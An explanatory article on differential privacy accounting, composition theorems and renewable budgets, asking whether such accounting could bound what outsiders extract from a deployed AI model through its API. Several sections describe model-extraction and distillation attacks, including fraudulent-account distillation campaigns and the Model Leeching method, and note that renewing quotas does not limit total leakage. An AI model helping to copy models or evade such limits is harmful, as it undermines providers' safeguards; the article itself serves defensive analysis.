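# Renewable privacy budgets and query quotas: can differential privacy accounting bound what is extracted from a deployed AI model?

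## What a privacy budget and a query quota each limit

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy that limits how much the results of a computation can reveal about any one person in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases, whose keepers want to publish totals and averages without exposing individuals. Google, Apple and the US Census Bureau have all used it since. It appeals to practitioners largely because they can add up the privacy loss from each answer and stop answering once the total reaches a preset limit, called the privacy budget. Some systems renew this budget on a schedule, as Apple's does daily.

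Companies that sell access to AI models run something that looks similar. A customer gets an allowance of queries, uses it up, and gets a new one a minute, a day or a month later. Outsiders meanwhile train copies of the models on the answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. (Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write.)

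To use privacy budget accounting to limit what outsiders extract from a model, a provider would need a quantity it can compute for each answer and add up across answers. The total would have to bound what a copier could have learned, and that bound would have to remain useful after the allowance refills.

### The definition

A mechanism is a randomised procedure that answers a question about secret data. Neighbouring inputs are two versions of the secret that the answers should not let anyone tell apart, usually two datasets that differ in one person's data. A mechanism M is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs D and D′ and every set S of possible answers,

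$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When delta is zero, the inequality means that no answer, or set of answers, is more than e^epsilon times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour. The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can swap places. Epsilon, the privacy loss, is therefore an upper bound on the natural log of that ratio. The ratio is at most 1.11 at epsilon 0.1, 2.72 at epsilon 1, and about 22,000 at epsilon 10.

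Delta is an allowance for failure, and it needs to be very small. A mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record out of a million in full satisfies the inequality with epsilon at zero and delta at one in a million. Practitioners therefore set delta well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) point out in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* that the guarantee is a property of the procedure, not of any particular dataset or answer. The guarantee also requires randomness. Suppose a hospital reports exactly how many of its patients have some disease, and the count is 413 with a certain patient in the data and 412 without. Anyone who knows every other patient's diagnosis can then work out that patient's. The standard remedy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails on both sides. Its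 scale is the most that one person can change the result, divided by epsilon. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so the published count is off by an average of 1 at epsilon 1 and 10 at epsilon 0.1.

The definition implies that nothing anyone does with an answer can increase the privacy loss unless they go back to the secret data. The literature calls this robustness to post-processing. It matters for copied models because training a new model on answers is post-processing, so if the answers carry a guarantee about some secret, a model trained on them carries it too.

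### One yes/no secret

Randomised response, the simplest differentially private mechanism, is older than the definition of differential privacy. It dates from 1965, when survey researchers wanted honest answers to embarrassing questions. The respondent flips a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. The reported answer is then true three times out of four. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so epsilon is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1.

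The coin can have any bias. *Setting $\varepsilon$ is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives the general rule for a question with K possible answers. The mechanism reports the true answer with probability e^epsilon/(K − 1 + e^epsilon) and otherwise picks one of the others uniformly at random. For a yes/no question, K is 2, so the probability of a true report is e^epsilon/(1 + e^epsilon). This is about 73% at epsilon 1 and about 52.5% at epsilon 0.1, barely better than the 50% of a random guess.

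If the interviewer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the respondent had evaded tax, a reported "yes" raises that to about 23% at epsilon 1 and about 11% at epsilon 0.1. In general, an answer can multiply the odds by at most e^epsilon, regardless of what the interviewer already knew.

The survey as a whole remains useful. If 30% of a large group have evaded tax, about 41% will report "yes" at epsilon 1, and the researcher can easily calculate the 30% from the 41% because they know the bias of the coin.

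Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also describe the guarantee as a limit on guessing. Someone trying to tell two neighbouring inputs apart can make two kinds of error, false alarms and missed detections. Under differential privacy, the rate of either error plus e^epsilon times the rate of the other must be at least 1 − delta. With delta at zero, epsilon at 1 and the two rates equal, the guesser is wrong at least 27% of the time. At the same epsilon, randomised response gives false reports at exactly this minimum rate, so it reveals as much about a yes/no secret as the definition permits.

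All of this concerns a single answer. Asking the same person again, with fresh coin flips, adds to the loss.

The same epsilon can produce far less accurate answers when there are more possible answers. Cyffers gives the example of asking for a person's favourite among 3,790 emoji. With epsilon at the log of 3, which gave a true answer 75% of the time in the yes/no survey, the mechanism reports a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. Restoring 75% accuracy requires an epsilon of about 9.3, which many researchers would call very high. A language model can give a practically countless number of answers, so intuitions from coin flips may not carry over well.

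### What the guarantee covers, and how much there is to spend

An epsilon means little without its unit of privacy, which is what differs between neighbouring inputs. The unit can be a person's whole history, one day of their activity, or a single event such as a purchase. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) made a standard form for describing real uses of differential privacy, which includes the unit, and filled it in for 21 such uses.

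The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines lists such uses on the blog *Ted is writing things*, and their units vary. One data release uses an epsilon of 0.44 for each of up to six daily statistics per user, for a total of 2.64 per user-day. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which reports how people move around, uses an epsilon of 2 per user-week. The two figures can't be compared directly because one covers a day of a person's data and the other a week, and neither is a guarantee for a whole year.

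The privacy budget is the total privacy loss, measured as epsilon, that a system may incur on one secret. The idea comes from an old observation that someone can work out a confidential database record by combining the answers to a series of innocent-looking queries. The database's operator therefore has to judge each new query in light of the earlier ones. Software called a privacy accountant does this by tracking the cumulative loss and keeping it within the budget.

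The form that Nanayakkara and colleagues designed also includes two details that published descriptions of a deployment can easily omit. One is the refreshment timeframe, which is how long the budget takes to reset. The other, for systems that several analysts can query, is how the operator divides the budget among them and whether the guarantee assumes that they do not share the answers they receive. Both have close counterparts in the sale of AI models. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "privacy hazards" for common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into a working system.

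### What a quota counts

Most companies serve their best AI models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends text to the company's servers, which run the model and send back an answer. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers learned in training, stay on the company's servers.

A quota limits how much of this a customer can do in a given period. OpenAI limits requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and whichever limit the customer reaches first applies. Google resets its daily count of requests at midnight Pacific time. Anthropic instead restores capacity continuously up to a maximum, a scheme called a token bucket, according to its *Rate limits*. For the model Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of the standard tiers allows 4,000 requests and 400,000 tokens of output per minute. Anthropic also caps monthly spending, from $500 in that tier to $200,000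 in the highest standard tier. A customer who reaches the cap regains access on the first of the next month.

All of these limits refill. A cap on what one customer may ever receive is not among them.

A quota measures how much a customer asks and how much computing that takes, whereas a privacy budget measures what the answers reveal. For most Anthropic models, text that the servers have recently processed and stored does not count towards the input limit, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute can send 10 million if 80% of them are already stored. This makes sense if the aim is to ration computing power, since stored text takes little of it to process again, but it is unrelated to how informative the answers are. OpenAI advises customers who are short of requests to combine several tasks in one request, so the number of requests can be lower than the number of questions.

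OpenAI says its limits protect against abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its machines. Its example of abuse is a flood of requests meant to disrupt the service, and it does not mention copying.

Every answer leaves less of a privacy budget for later queries, but past use can raise a customer's query quota. At all three companies, customers with a longer record of use or spending move up to higher tiers with larger allowances.

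Finally, a privacy budget counts everything that anyone learns about a person's data against one total, at least until it resets, whereas a quota counts only the use made by one customer or project. OpenAI and Anthropic set quotas for each customer organisation (OpenAI also sets them for each project within it), and Google sets them for each project. Two customers who ask the same model the same question therefore draw on separate quotas.

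### Four things to extract

"Extraction" covers several activities, and papers classify them differently. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) divides them by whether they target the model's functionality, its training data, or the prompts people write to steer it. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying language models that grade other models' work, separates functionality from internal components. For a question about budgets, the useful way to classify extraction is by what is secret, because differential privacy guarantees nothing specific until someone defines which inputs are neighbours. This classification gives four targets that need separate treatment.

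Training records are the documents, messages or images from which the model learned. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) attributes their extraction to language models memorising parts of their training text and sometimes reproducing them. The definition of differential privacy applies here without modification, because the secret is a dataset and neighbouring inputs are two training sets that differ in one record or in one person's records.

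The parameters are a different kind of secret, because a thief who had all of them would have the model itself. *JudgeStealer* cites an attack on one component, the complete embedding projection layer of a language model, which is the table of numbers that links the model's internal state to the words it can produce. The paper describes component theft as a particular danger for models that run on phones and other devices an attacker can get hold of. It is not obvious what would count as neighbouring inputs in this case. Defining them as two models that differ in a single parameter would hide only one number out of billions, which would not protect the developer's investment.

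Most commercial copying aims to reproduce a model's general behaviour, or skill. The copier needs a new model that answers in much the same way, not the original parameters. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that being able to send inputs and receive outputs is enough. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *JudgeStealer* describes an early attack called Model Leeching, in which the attacker wrote a prompt template for a particular task, collected ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, and trained a much smaller model to match them. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates such attacks as relatively easy where there are no access controls or query limits.

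AI companies routinely and legitimately use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation by rivals. Three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 exchanges per account. Eight months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. These percentages don't measure how much skill the remaining 1 to 10% can pass on.

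Finally, specific hazardous knowledge is information such as how to make a biological weapon. A good enough copy of a model's general behaviour may include it, and in its February account, Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Limiting the number of answers protects this knowledge less than it protects a skill, because someone who wants one dangerous procedure may need only one good answer, while a copier who gets a tenth of the intended data will probably end up with a worse model. A few pages of instructions come to a few thousand tokens, a small fraction of what the lowest standard tier for Claude Opus 5.5 allows per minute.

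## How composition theorems add up the loss from repeated queries

An employer that pays for its staff's health insurance may get a regular count of how many of them are receiving prenatal care. The count identifies nobody, but if it rises by one just after a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving that care. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, uses this example to show how answers that look harmless separately can be revealing together. Adding noise to each count makes the change harder to detect, but if each count has fresh noise, the employer can average out the noise over repeated counts. Composition theorems give the total privacy loss from several answers about the same secret.

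### Losses add

Basic composition, the simplest rule, says that the total epsilon is at most the sum of the epsilons of the individual answers. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proved this for Laplace noise in their original 2006 paper. Dwork, McSherry and three colleagues extended it to mechanisms in general the same year.

The proof is short. The probability of a whole series of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the ones before it. Replacing a dataset D with its neighbour D′ changes each factor by at most e raised to that answer's epsilon. When the factors multiply, the exponents add:

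$$\frac{P[y_1,\dots,y_k \mid D]}{P[y_1,\dots,y_k \mid D']}=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P[y_i\mid D,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}]}{P[y_i\mid D',\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}]}\le e^{\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_k}$$

This argument also covers an analyst who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, as people usually do. The mechanism that answers each question satisfies its epsilon guarantee whatever the earlier answers were, so the bound on each factor still holds.

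*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) explains that the theorem holds even when an attacker chooses two neighbouring databases, a question and a mechanism in each round, based on the earlier answers. A hidden bit, fixed across all rounds, determines which database in each pair supplies the answer, and the attacker tries to work out the bit. The databases can differ between rounds, so the total also covers a person whose hospital, insurer and employer all publish statistics. Each mechanism need only satisfy its stated epsilon and use fresh randomness.

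Deltas add up too. If a system gives one answer a day, each with a delta of one in a million, its total delta after a year is 365 in a million.

By basic composition, 1,000 answers at epsilon 0.1 have a total epsilon of 100, and 365 answers at epsilon 1 have a total of 365. Neither total guarantees anything useful, since e^100 is a number with 44 digits. Publishing 1,000 counts with a total epsilon of 1 requires an epsilon of 0.001 for each, and each count is then off by 1,000 on average.

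### Why the plain sum is usually too high

Suppose an interviewer asks the same person the same yes/no question every day for a year, using randomised response at epsilon 1, and the person flips fresh coins each time. The total privacy loss reaches 365 only if all the reports are the same, which has a probability of less than one in 10^49.

On average, about 267 of the reports are true and 98 are false. A false report is evidence for the wrong answer, so it cancels a true one. The surplus of 169 true reports gives a loss of 169, less than half of the plain sum. With 1,000 questions at epsilon 0.1, about 525 reports are true and 475 are false. Each of the 50 surplus reports adds 0.1, so the average loss is 5, compared with a plain sum of 100.

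The person may tell the truth more often than average by chance. As with any series of coin flips, the typical size of such a deviation grows with the square root of the number of flips. Advanced composition takes the average loss, adds an allowance for bad luck, and lets delta cover the rare outcomes that exceed even that. For k answers that each have the same epsilon and no delta of their own, Kairouz and colleagues give the total as

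$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = k\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}$$

The part before the plus sign is exactly the average loss in the survey, and the part after it is the allowance.

This formula holds for all differentially private mechanisms because none can lose privacy faster than repeated randomised response with the same parameters. For any given pair of neighbouring inputs, one can reproduce a mechanism's output by post-processing a randomised response with the same epsilon (and, if the mechanism has a delta, the same small chance of full disclosure).

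Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved the first advanced composition theorem in 2010. They used a looser bound on the average loss, with e^epsilon − 1 in place of the fraction. The table compares the rules at a total delta of 10^-6.

| Rule | 1,000 answers at epsilon 0.1 | 365 answers at epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 100 | 365 |
| Advanced composition, 2010 formula | 10.5 + 16.6 = 27.1 | 627.2 + 100.4 = 727.6 |
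| Advanced composition, sharper formula | 5.0 + 16.6 = 21.6 | 168.7 + 100.4 = 269.1 |
| Exact total | about 19.4 | about 245 |

At epsilon 0.1 the looser bound makes little difference, but at epsilon 1 the 2010 formula gives a total for a year of daily answers that is twice the plain sum. Once epsilon exceeds the natural log of 2, about 0.69, e^epsilon − 1 is greater than 1, so the bound on the average loss alone is larger than the plain sum, however many answers there are. All of these bounds are valid, so an accountant can use whichever is lowest.

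The exact totals in the last row also come from a formula by Kairouz and colleagues, who constructed mechanisms that reach them. An accountant would therefore have to know more about a mechanism than its epsilon and delta to prove a smaller total. In *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), Jack Murtagh and Salil Vadhan compared the rules at epsilon 0.005 and found that the 2010 formula gave a total about 30 to 40% above the exact one.

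In advanced composition, only the allowance for bad luck grows with the square root of the number of answers, though people often say that the whole loss does. At delta 10^-6, the average loss overtakes this allowance after about 11,000 answers if epsilon is 0.1, and after about 130 if epsilon is 1. From then on, the total grows more and more nearly in proportion to the number of answers, at a rate approaching about 0.005 per answer at epsilon 0.1 and 0.46 at epsilon 1. The plain sum is the tighter bound for very short series, such as the first 30 answers at epsilon 0.1.

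### Concentrated and Rényi accounting

Advanced composition works best when the accountant applies it once, at the end. If the accountant instead splits the 1,000 answers at epsilon 0.1 into ten batches of 100, applies the formula to each batch with a delta of 10^-7, and adds the results, the total comes to about 62 instead of 21.6. The total is higher because each batch's result includes its own allowance for bad luck, and the accountant adds all ten allowances together.

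Concentrated differential privacy avoids this by keeping the running total in a different unit, rho. Let Z be the realised loss, meaning the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the answer that actually came out under two neighbouring inputs. In the survey, Z is plus epsilon for a true report and minus epsilon for a false one. A mechanism has a given rho if, for all neighbouring inputs and every t ≥ 0, the average of e^(tZ) satisfies

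$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right]\le e^{t(t+1)\rho}$$

For independent answers, these averages multiply, so the rhos add. Steinke proves that they also add when the analyst chooses the questions along the way. A mechanism with a given epsilon has a rho of at most epsilon²/2, and the accountant can convert the total back at the end for any delta:

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$$

At epsilon 0.1, each answer adds 0.005 to rho. A thousand answers add up to a rho of 5, which converts to an epsilon of 21.6, the same as the sharper formula gives. The 365 answers at epsilon 1 add up to a rho of 182.5, which converts to an epsilon of 282.9. This is a little above the 269.1 in the table because epsilon²/2 overstates the average loss when epsilon is not small.

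The calculation can also start from the desired total. A total epsilon of 1 with a delta of 10^-6 allows a rho of about 0.0175. Dividing that rho evenly among 1,000 counts gives each an epsilon of about 0.0059, so each count is off by about 170 on average, compared with 1,000 under basic composition.

Concentrated accounting is especially convenient for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. This noise has no finite epsilon when delta is zero, because very rare noise values can make the loss arbitrarily large. But its rho is simply the square of the most that one person can change the result, divided by twice the variance of the noise.

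Rényi differential privacy uses the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It sets a separate limit for each value of t instead of one rho for all of them. The accountant adds up the losses separately for each t and at the end uses the t that gives the lowest epsilon. This is useful for training AI models, where each of many thousands of steps uses a random sample of the records. Sampling greatly reduces the privacy loss from each step. A mechanism at epsilon 1 that uses a random 1% of the records has an epsilon of only about 0.017 for the whole dataset. A single rho describes such steps poorly, so Abadi and colleagues used the more detailed method for deep learning in 2016, under the name "moments accountant". According to Steinke, newer methods track the whole distribution of the loss numerically and can get as close to the exact total as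 the user likes.

### When the cost of a query depends on earlier answers

The original theorems let the analyst choose questions along the way, but *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) points out that the number of queries and the epsilon of each must be settled in advance. Real analysts don't work like this. One might get a rough count at epsilon 0.01, then run a precise one at epsilon 1 only if the rough count looks interesting. Another might keep asking until some answer exceeds a threshold. Nobody can say beforehand how many queries that will take, so nobody can state a total epsilon for it.

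Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this situation. A privacy filter checks each query before it runs and stops the series if the query could take the total loss over a preset limit. A strictly enforced privacy budget is a privacy filter. A privacy odometer has no preset limit. After each query it reports an upper bound on the loss so far, and the probability that any of its reports is too low is at most delta.

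With basic composition, both tools only have to add up the epsilons spent. Choosing the epsilons along the way adds no further loss, as *DDUO* (2021), a paper on tracking privacy loss while a program runs, also notes. Advanced composition includes an allowance for bad luck that is large enough if the analyst looks only once, after a number of answers chosen in advance. An analyst who can look after every answer, and stop when the answers have been unusually revealing, has many chances to exceed the allowance, so the overall probability of exceeding it can be greater than delta.

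Rogers and colleagues use this stopping strategy to prove that an odometer must sometimes report slightly more loss than the advanced formula gives. This penalty grows extremely slowly with the number of people in the data and disappears when delta is far below one divided by that number, as it should be anyway. Filters avoid the penalty, and their bound is larger than the advanced formula's by only a constant factor. By the paper's formula, a filter needs a preset total of about 31 to allow 1,000 answers at epsilon 0.1, compared with 27 under the 2010 theorem.

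In 2021, Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic removed even this extra loss. They showed that under concentrated or Rényi accounting, the analyst can choose each query's privacy loss along the way, as long as the total stays within a preset limit. A filter that stops at a total rho of 5 therefore guarantees the same epsilon of 21.6 as a series of 1,000 answers planned in advance.

### Why the total cannot stay small for ever

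Even a better composition theorem could not let a system give accurate answers indefinitely while revealing little. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim ruled this out in 2003, before differential privacy existed. They modelled a database as one secret bit per person, such as whether each of 10,000 patients has a certain disease. An attacker can ask how many patients in any chosen group have the disease, and the database answers with an error of at most E.

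Suppose the attacker gets an answer for every possible group and then looks for a column of bits that agrees with all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true column qualifies. Any column that qualifies is wrong about at most 4E patients. One group consists of the patients who have the disease but whom the attacker's column lists as healthy. The true count for this group is its full size, and the count from the attacker's column is zero. Both are within E of the database's answer, so they differ by at most 2E, and the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, the column lists at most 2E healthy patients as ill. If every answer is within 100 of the truth, the attacker is wrong about at most 400 of the 10,000 patients and has at least 96% of the database right.

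No one could ask about all 2^10,000 groups. Dinur and Nissim also proved a more practical version, in which the attacker asks about randomly chosen groups and finds a suitable column with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. For n people, about n(log n)² questions are enough, or around a million for 10,000 patients. If the errors are small compared with the square root of n, here 100, the attacker recovers all but a small fraction of the bits.

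Enough differentially private answers can also expose a database. If a million counts each have Laplace noise added at epsilon 1, almost certainly none will be off by more than 20. Someone who collected that many counts about 10,000 patients could expect to rebuild most of the database. The accounting reflects this risk, since even the sharper formula gives a total epsilon of about 467,000.

The alternative is to make the answers less accurate as their number grows. In 2014, Mark Bun, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved a minimum for the accuracy lost. Steinke presents a version for mechanisms that publish the share of people who have each yes/no attribute in a table. For a fixed epsilon, the typical error per answer must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of answers, until the answers are close to useless. With 1,000 people, a million attributes and a total epsilon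 of 1, any such mechanism has a typical error of at least 3.6 percentage points on some dataset. Advanced composition achieves the same square-root growth, so future theorems can improve on it only by constant factors.

A system can answer queries forever on a finite privacy budget if it uses less and less of it on each answer. Epsilons of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, but by the tenth answer a count is off by about 1,000 on average. Some tasks don't require accurate answers to arbitrary questions. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies an abstract algorithm that sees a stream of examples from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. The paper proves that the algorithm can do this forever with only finitely many mistakes, while a single epsilon covers the entire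 stream of outputs. That epsilon protects one example in the input stream. The algorithm is also free to choose which valid string to produce, whereas a database has to answer whatever its users ask.

### What every composition theorem assumes

All of these theorems rest on three premises, and a total calculated without any one of them may be far too low.

Each answer must be random, with a known epsilon. An exact count, like the hospital's 413 patients, generally has no finite epsilon, and including even one such count in the series makes the bound on the total infinite. Adding noise can also fail to achieve the intended epsilon. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a flaw in many implementations of Laplace noise, in which ordinary computer arithmetic leaves gaps in the range of possible outputs, so that a few queries are enough to breach the guarantee. Language models usually choose their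 words at random too, but their answers have no known epsilon unless the provider can bound how much the probabilities could change under a neighbouring secret.

The accountant must also count every answer about the secret. The product in the proof of basic composition includes everything the attacker has seen, regardless of who asked or which system replied. Suppose an accountant records 1,000 answers at epsilon 0.1 and the attacker has obtained another 1,000 such answers elsewhere. The sharper formula gives a total of 33.5, but the accountant would calculate only 21.6 from its records.

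Finally, the system must not reset the count. The formulas don't depend on when a query was answered. An answer from years ago adds as much to the total as one from this morning, because the attacker can keep both. If a system resets its counter every day while the secret stays the same, the true total keeps growing.

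## What daily renewal does to the total, and when it is sound

### Apple's daily refill

In 2016 Apple began collecting statistics from Macs and iPhones under local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise to its owner's data before sending them, so the owner doesn't have to trust Apple with the true values. At first Apple published neither the epsilon nor the rules for spending it. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out both from the software. They decompiled the code, ran it under a debugger, edited its configuration files, and typed emoji and unfamiliar words to see what the reports to Apple contained.

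The software added noise to each item, such as one emoji, at an epsilon of 1 or 2. It kept a balance for each kind of data. Every 18 hours it picked items for a report, up to the number the balance allowed, and subtracted one from the balance for each item. Once a day it added a fixed amount to the balance, regardless of how much the device had already sent.

| Kind of data | Epsilon per item | Items added to the balance each day | Epsilon permitted per day |
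|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deep links (links to content inside apps) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

Unused balance rolled over. A user who typed no emoji for 20 days had a balance of 20. If they then typed two emoji in each of ten languages, the software would report ten of them that day and ten the next. The permitted privacy loss was therefore 16 times the number of days since the user opted in, or 5,840 after a year. The sharper composition formula lowers that only to about 3,600.

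The loss users could actually incur was smaller. Deep links did not yet work on macOS, so the possible loss there was 6 per day. They did work on iOS 10.1.1, but that version allowed only one new word per day, so its total was 14 per day. Tang and colleagues also examined a test version of iOS 11, which permitted a loss of at least 43 per day.

Apple disputed these totals. It told Wired that users opt in to the collection, that the researchers had added epsilons for unrelated kinds of data, and that it does not build profiles of people over time. It also said it discards IP addresses and anything else that could tie a report to a person. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, replied that differential privacy is supposed to hold even if the company behaves as badly as possible. A company can change its other safeguards without users finding out.

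Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what an epsilon of 14 per day could mean. Suppose someone's phone reports every day that they have a one-in-a-million medical condition. One report can multiply the odds that they have it by e^14, or about 1.2 million, so the company is roughly 50% sure after the first day and practically certain after the second.

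Apple has since published its parameters for iOS 11 in an overview, *Differential Privacy*. It gives an epsilon of 2 for each report on health data types and 4 for any other report, with a limit of one or two reports per day for each feature. If every feature has its own limit, the epsilons add up to 38 per day. Apple keeps the data for up to 18 months, without identifiers or IP addresses. The overview mentions a "strict limit" on each user's contributions, but it lists only daily limits and describes the aim as protecting activity "in a given time period". A more recent Apple post about Apple Intelligence features again stresses that reports carry no IP address or linkable ID, but gives no epsilon or daily limit.

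### What a month of reports reveals

Suppose a phone stores one yes/no fact that never changes, such as whether its owner has diabetes. It reports the fact every day by randomised response at epsilon 1, with fresh noise each time. Each report uses up the daily budget of 1, which the system refills overnight. Each report is true with probability 73.1%.

An attacker who keeps the reports can take a majority vote. After a week, the vote is right if at least four of the seven reports are true, which has a probability of

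$$\sum_{i=4}^{7}\binom{7}{i}\,0.731^{\,i}\;0.269^{\,7-i}\approx 0.911$$

The table gives the same calculation for other periods, and for a daily epsilon of 0.1.

| Days of reports | Total epsilon at 1 per day | Majority is right, at 1 per day | Majority is right, at 0.1 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| 7 | 7 | 91.1% | 55% |
| 31 | 31 | 99.7% | 61% |
| 365 | 365 | practically always | 83% |

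The phone never exceeds its daily budget, yet after a month the attacker knows the answer. A smaller daily epsilon only delays this, because a renewed budget limits how fast information gets out but not the total. Similarly, someone copying an AI model under a renewed quota only has to wait for more answers.

Access Now's *Differential privacy, part 2*, an explainer from a digital rights organisation, concludes that privacy budgets must be permanent. Anyone who has used up a budget must never again be able to query the same data. This is right if the data are the same and the attacker can combine the answers. Renewal can be sound if new data arrive with their own budget, if the privacy guarantee covers only one day or one event, if old data lose their sensitivity, if the system stores and reuses its noisy answers, or if nobody can link one day's reports to the next day's.

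A deployed AI model is a hard case for all five, because its weights are the same secret every day. We assume for now that the provider adds noise to each answer and knows each answer's epsilon with respect to some pair of neighbouring models.

### New data with their own budget

*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes Sage, a system that lets companies keep retraining machine learning models on a stream of user data indefinitely, with a fixed limit on the privacy loss. Sage divides the stream into blocks, for instance one per day, and gives each block its own budget. Training a model uses up budget only in the blocks the model trains on. Sage permanently retires a block once its budget is used up.

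Suppose each day's data form a block with a budget of 1, and every week a company trains a model on the latest 28 days of data at epsilon 0.25. Each block goes into four models, which use up its budget, and the company then retires it. New blocks keep arriving, so the company can keep training indefinitely. If a single budget of 1 covered the whole stream, training would have to stop after the fourth model.

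This method, block composition, follows from the proof of basic composition. Two neighbouring streams differ in one record, which belongs to one block. A model that didn't use that block has the same output probabilities under both streams, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the product of probability ratios. Only the models that used the block add to the privacy loss, so the loss for the whole stream is the largest loss of any single block. Lécuyer and colleagues prove that this still holds when new data depend on earlier models, as when people click on what a recommendation model has shown them.

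In tests on records of New York taxi rides and online adverts, with a total epsilon of 1 for the stream, Sage could take on up to 0.7 new models per hour and release each within a day. With older accounting methods, the wait exceeded three days once more than 0.5 models arrived per hour.

In these tests the guarantee covered one event, such as a single taxi ride. Someone who takes a taxi every day has records in every block, each with a separate budget, so there is no fixed limit on what the models reveal about that person's habits. Sage could make each user a block instead. New budget would then arrive only when new users joined, and Lécuyer and colleagues think a mature company is unlikely to gain users fast enough.

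LinkedIn uses a looser version of the same argument for a service through which marketers query what its members read and share. In *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API*, Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020) justify refreshing the budget on the grounds that the data turns over, since LinkedIn keeps it for 30 days. Desfontaines puts the budget at a total epsilon of 34.9 per month for each analyst. A record that arrives in the middle of one month is still there in the next, so an analyst can query it under two budgets, for a worst-case total of 69.8. LinkedIn also assumes that analysts don't share their answers.

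A deployed model has no such turnover, because its weights stay the same from one day to the next. Lécuyer and colleagues note that if a database never grows, even block composition eventually runs out of budget, because no new blocks appear. A provider that followed Sage's rule would therefore have to retire the model once its budget was gone.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, adapted software that allocates a data centre's processors and memory so that it also allocates privacy budgets. They had to redesign the scheduling because a processor is free again when a job ends, but a spent privacy budget never comes back. A quota that rations processors can therefore refill, but refilling it doesn't undo what earlier answers revealed.

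### A promise about one day

Renewal is also sound if a company promises less. If neighbouring inputs differ in only one day of a person's activity, the guarantee protects each day separately, and a fresh daily budget covers it in full. Many of the deployments Desfontaines lists work this way. Wikimedia's statistics on page views have an epsilon of 0.72 per user-day. Microsoft's data on how long people use particular Windows apps have an epsilon of 1.672 for every six hours.

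Such a promise protects one-off events, such as a visit to a clinic's website last Tuesday. It is much weaker for facts that affect the data every day, because a guarantee of epsilon for one day implies only a guarantee of k times epsilon for k days. For example, Desfontaines calculates that LinkedIn's reports on the skills employers look for have an epsilon of 0.3 for a person's skills information in a single month. But each monthly report covers the previous five years, so if someone's skills stay the same, the total eventually reaches 6.

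A series of reports can reveal a lasting fact about a person even when the reported value changes every day. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the method Apple uses for emoji. The attacker takes a series of one user's noisy reports, groups all emoji into pools by skin tone, and uses the known properties of the noise to calculate which pool the user most probably prefers. The user may pick a different emoji every day, but each choice still reflects the same preferred skin tone.

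Gadotti and colleagues ran the attack on simulated users with Apple's published epsilons. With enough reports, it did much better than random guessing. The most vulnerable users were those who often chose emoji with a skin tone and nearly always chose the same tone. In some cases the noise protected users little more than sending the true emoji would have. The attack also worked very well on Twitter data from people who often used skin-tone emoji.

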